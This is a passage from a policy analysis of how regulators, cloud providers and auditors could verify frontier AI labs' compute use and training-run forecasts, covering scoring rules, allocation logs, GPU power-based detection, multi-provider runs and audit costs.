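Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could refuse access until the customer proves it has notified the government of a run above the threshold. This would make it much harder to omit a large run altogether. It wouldn't stop a lab from booking 57 days and extending later, but the bill would show the extra three days. If detection were almost certain, the penalty needed to offset the $20 million gain in the earlier example would fall from $200 million to about $20 million, provided the regulator could also prove intent.

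Banking history suggests that a duty to report has little effect until someone enforces it. Egan and Heim recount that US banks largely ignored the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, while regulators didn't enforce them. After one bank received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports increased sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid being reported.

Executive Order 14110 adopted part of the know-your-customer idea. It required the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained very large models. American labs were to report their own runs, but the order included no procedure for checking those reports.

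### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies, rather than compute providers, regularly report how much computing goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. He wants companies to slow down the development of more capable models, which he calls pacing, and argues that nobody could trust a company's promise to do so without knowing how it uses its chips.

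Auditors would check that a company is using the chips they can see as it claims, and that it isn't using other chips for something else. Lifland argues that a rule requiring approval before each training run would need both checks, because a company could otherwise train on chips the auditors didn't know about.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a procedure for this. The company keeps a database of every job with the chip-hours used, the type of chip and the time. The entry for a research job also lists the owner, the code and the datasets, and links to any other jobs that the research job started. The company converts different chips into a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s, and sorts the jobs into categories using both AI and human judgement.

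Every two weeks or so, it publishes the totals, its method and an estimate of the error. Dean and Larsen give two examples, one for a company developing new models at full speed and one for a company that has agreed to slow down:

| Use of chips | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development that makes AI more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Other research and development, such as safety work | 4% | 11% |
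| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| Customer work that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |

A large training run belongs in the first row with thousands of experiments, so the published figures wouldn't show it separately, though the database would. These proposals also don't ask for forecasts of when a run will start or how likely it is, but a provider or regulator could score such forecasts against the log.

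Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand a company determined to mislead its auditors, but they argue that further measures would limit the error to about 6% even then. In the blog version of the proposal (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they say they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

A 6% error, though small for a company's accounts, would be large for a regulator. If a lab has 390,000 chips, roughly what Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill would pay for, 6% is 23,400 chips. That many H100s at 40% utilisation would perform 4.9 × 10²⁵ operations in 60 days. They would pass the EU's threshold within two weeks and 10²⁶ operations in about four months. An audit with that margin could confirm that a lab had cut its research by two thirds, but it couldn't rule out an undeclared run of moderate size.

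### Charging for the difference

Suppose a provider sets aside 50,000 chips for 60 days from 1 March, a total of 72 million chip-hours. The lab thinks there is a 70% chance that its run will be ready on 1 March and use the whole block. Otherwise the run will be ready six weeks later and use only the last 18 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. On average, the lab expects to use

0.7 × 72 million + 0.3 × 21.6 million = 56.9 million chip-hours

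which is 79% of the block. After the 60 days, the provider looks up the run in the log and charges $100 million × (x − q)², where q is the share of the block in the forecast and x is the share in the log. This is the same quadratic penalty as in the reservation contract, applied to an amount instead of a yes-or-no event.

| Outcome | Use in the log | Charge if the lab forecast 56.9 million | Charge if the lab forecast 72 million |
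|---|---|---|---|
| Ready on 1 March | 72 million | $4.4 million | $0 |
| Ready six weeks later | 21.6 million | $24.0 million | $49.0 million |
| Average at the lab's odds | 56.9 million | $10.3 million | $14.7 million |

Claiming to be certain of a March start would raise the lab's average charge by $4.4 million compared with an honest forecast, even though the lab would pay less in the more likely case.

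The contract would have to define use. If 7% of the chips stood idle during a run that started on time, the provider would bill for 72 million chip-hours but the chips would work for only 67 million. If the honest lab's report were scored against working hours instead of billed hours, the lab would owe $2.0 million instead of $4.4 million. Idle time might be the lab's fault or the result of broken hardware, so the provider shouldn't decide alone how to count it.

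A forecast of total chip-hours also leaves out the probability of each date. A lab certain to use exactly 79% of the block would give the same number as this lab, which is unsure between two dates. To learn the probabilities, the provider would have to ask for them and score them against the daily entries.

Once payments depend on the log, a lab has a reason to misreport how it has used its chips as well as how it plans to use them. In the example, a late run costs the lab nearly $20 million more than an on-time one. If the lab used the idle weeks for smaller experiments, it would save that amount by having those experiments logged as part of the big run. The provider's bill would be the same either way, so only someone who could inspect the jobs would notice.

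### Checking what a job was for

Egan and Heim acknowledge that a provider can ask a customer what it uses the chips for but will often struggle to verify the answer. Heavy use could come from training a model or from serving it to millions of users. An auditor inside the lab has a better chance of telling which, because the log records the code and data used in each job.

But an auditor may still be unable to classify a job. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a forerunner of the November proposals, predicts that regulators will have great difficulty telling safety research from work that makes AI more capable, because much research does both and the company knows far more about it than the regulator. The post suggests requiring companies to publish the code and results of anything they count as safety research, so that a company that mislabelled other work would be giving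 it to its competitors. That couldn't work for a flagship training run, which no lab would publish. But an auditor checking a forecast has a narrower question to answer, which is whether a given job trained the model named in the forecast, and should usually be able to answer it from the code and data.

Dean and Larsen would also have the company describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classifies as not making AI more capable, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. A mislabelled project that used 10% of the computing in that category would have about a 96% chance of appearing at least once, compared with 26% for a project that used 1%. The method is therefore best at finding large errors, and the auditor still has to recognise a mislabelled project from its description.

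Physical measurements could reduce the need to trust the lab's own log. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current going into a GPU while it was idle, training a model or answering queries. He fitted a detector to the permitted work, which was everything except training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of recording that contained training, including training he had tried to disguise in five ways. But the detector depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. It raised constant alarms when that recording was incomplete and could miss hidden training when it was corrupted.

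The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but if that rate held, a single detector would produce about 160 false alarms in 60 days. The detector distinguishes training from other work but doesn't distinguish one training run from another. It would therefore help to expose an undeclared run, but it couldn't confirm that a lab had trained the model it forecast.

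### Runs spread over several providers

A bill covers only one provider's chips. Anthropic rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, and none of them can tell from its own records how much compute Anthropic uses in total. If a lab split the example run evenly between two providers, each would record 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and neither would see a run above 10²⁶.

Heim and colleagues call this one of their scheme's main technical challenges, because providers would find it hard to combine their data, and they call for more research on it. They also argue that a threshold set slightly above current models could deter labs from trying. They assumed that each new generation of models would need about ten times as much computing as the last, so a lab would have to divide a run among more than ten providers to keep each share below the threshold. The argument still works for the largest runs,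 such as the run of 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations that Nesov guessed Anthropic would do next, which would need at least 16 providers. It doesn't work for a run that barely exceeds the threshold, or for the many recent Claude models that took less than 10²⁶ operations in total.

Separate records can also make an honest lab look unreliable. Suppose a lab is certain to train in March but hasn't decided between two providers, so it tells each one that there is a 50% chance it will train there. Under the quadratic charge, it owes each provider $25 million, whichever one it chooses. That is fair for capacity planning, because each provider had to prepare for a customer that might not come. But a regulator that added up the two forecasts would find that the lab had correctly predicted one run.

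Somebody therefore has to combine both the forecasts and the records. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict what providers, as competitors, can tell each other about customers. They recommend official guidance and point out that the antitrust authorities have accepted companies sharing information about cybersecurity threats. They also mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both of their lists without revealing the rest. Two providers could use it to learn that they had a customer in common, but they would still have to add up that customer's use. A regulator that received reports from all providers could add it up without showing any of them the others' figures.

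### Labs that own their chips

A lab that trains in its own data centre has no outside provider to check its report. Heim and colleagues warn that a lab and its in-house provider share an interest in false reporting, and suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections. Dean and Larsen's log would cover these chips too, because it starts with the company that uses them.

Lifland's second check, that the company has no chips outside the log, is harder. Heim and colleagues discuss a register of sales and transfers of advanced chips, which would give auditors a total to compare with the log. If the register listed 400,000 chips for a lab and the log covered 390,000, the auditor could ask about the other 10,000. They might be broken, still in boxes or rented to somebody else. As labs lease more equipment for their own sites, regulators will have to rely more on such inventories and less on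 cloud bills.

### Cancelled runs and phantom jobs

If a lab cancels a run, the log for March looks the same as after a phantom booking, and so does the quadratic charge.

The log for the preceding months could help to distinguish phantom bookings, which the lab never meant to use, from real runs that were cancelled. A lab that intends to train a large model first runs smaller experiments, prepares data and tests its code on many chips. Suppose 10% of bookings are phantoms, and labs cancel 20% of the real ones. Then 36% of unused bookings are phantoms. Suppose also that an auditor would find preparatory work for 95% of the cancelled runs but only 10% of the phantoms. If the auditor finds such work for an unused booking, the chance that it was a phantom falls to about 6%. If not, the chance rises to 91%.

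These rates are invented. A lab could also do some preparatory work just for show, but convincing preparation for a 50,000-chip run would take up chips and engineers' time, making a phantom booking more expensive. Checking for preparation would also protect a lab that had cancelled or postponed a run for safety reasons, since the auditor could see both the preparation and the decision to stop. The provider can't make this check unless the lab did all of its preparation on the provider's chips and let the auditor inspect it.

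### Confidentiality and cost

A full log would be more sensitive than any single forecast because it would list the code and data behind every experiment. A rival with access to it could learn what a lab had tried and what had failed. To limit this risk, Dean and Larsen would publish only the totals and a few project descriptions and leave the rest to the auditor. Even the totals could reveal the start of a run. If a lab with 390,000 chips moved 50,000 of them from serving customers to training, the published share for research would rise by 13 percentage points within weeks, though it wouldn't change if the chips came from other experiments. Publishing the totals a few months late would solve most of this problem without affecting the score.

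Better tools might let auditors check a job while seeing less of it. Heim and colleagues describe chips with a sealed area in which a customer could prove a fact about a job, such as the amount of computing it took, without revealing its code or data. *AViD Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports on a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed this and other ways of producing evidence without unrestricted access to a company's models or machines. But David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concluded in a December survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), that the technical tools weren't ready to deploy. For now, checking the content of a job requires trusting a person to look at it.

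Such checks can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite estimates that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime. They expect a much smaller burden for computing, because only a few providers and customers would exceed the threshold. Inspectors could also concentrate on the biggest jobs. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes this as a way to stop AI systems from designing their successors. The approach suits training runs even better, because a run on 50,000 chips would be among the largest jobs in any lab's log.

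As a rough guide to the cost of an audit, METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of AI tokens (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). If every fortnightly audit of a lab cost that much, the total would be $10.4 million a year, or less than 0.03% of Anthropic's annual spending on computing at its third-quarter rate. Salaries would add to this, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a frontier lab.

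Finding auditors who are both competent and independent may be harder. OpenAI paid for the credits that METR used to investigate OpenAI's models. A California bill, SB 813, is intended to certify independent verifiers by 2028, which is late for labs already planning their 2027 runs. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. These changes affect counting chip-hours less than judging what a model can do, because the unit stays the same when the training method changes. But auditors will need to understand the new methods to decide which hours belonged to the forecasted run.
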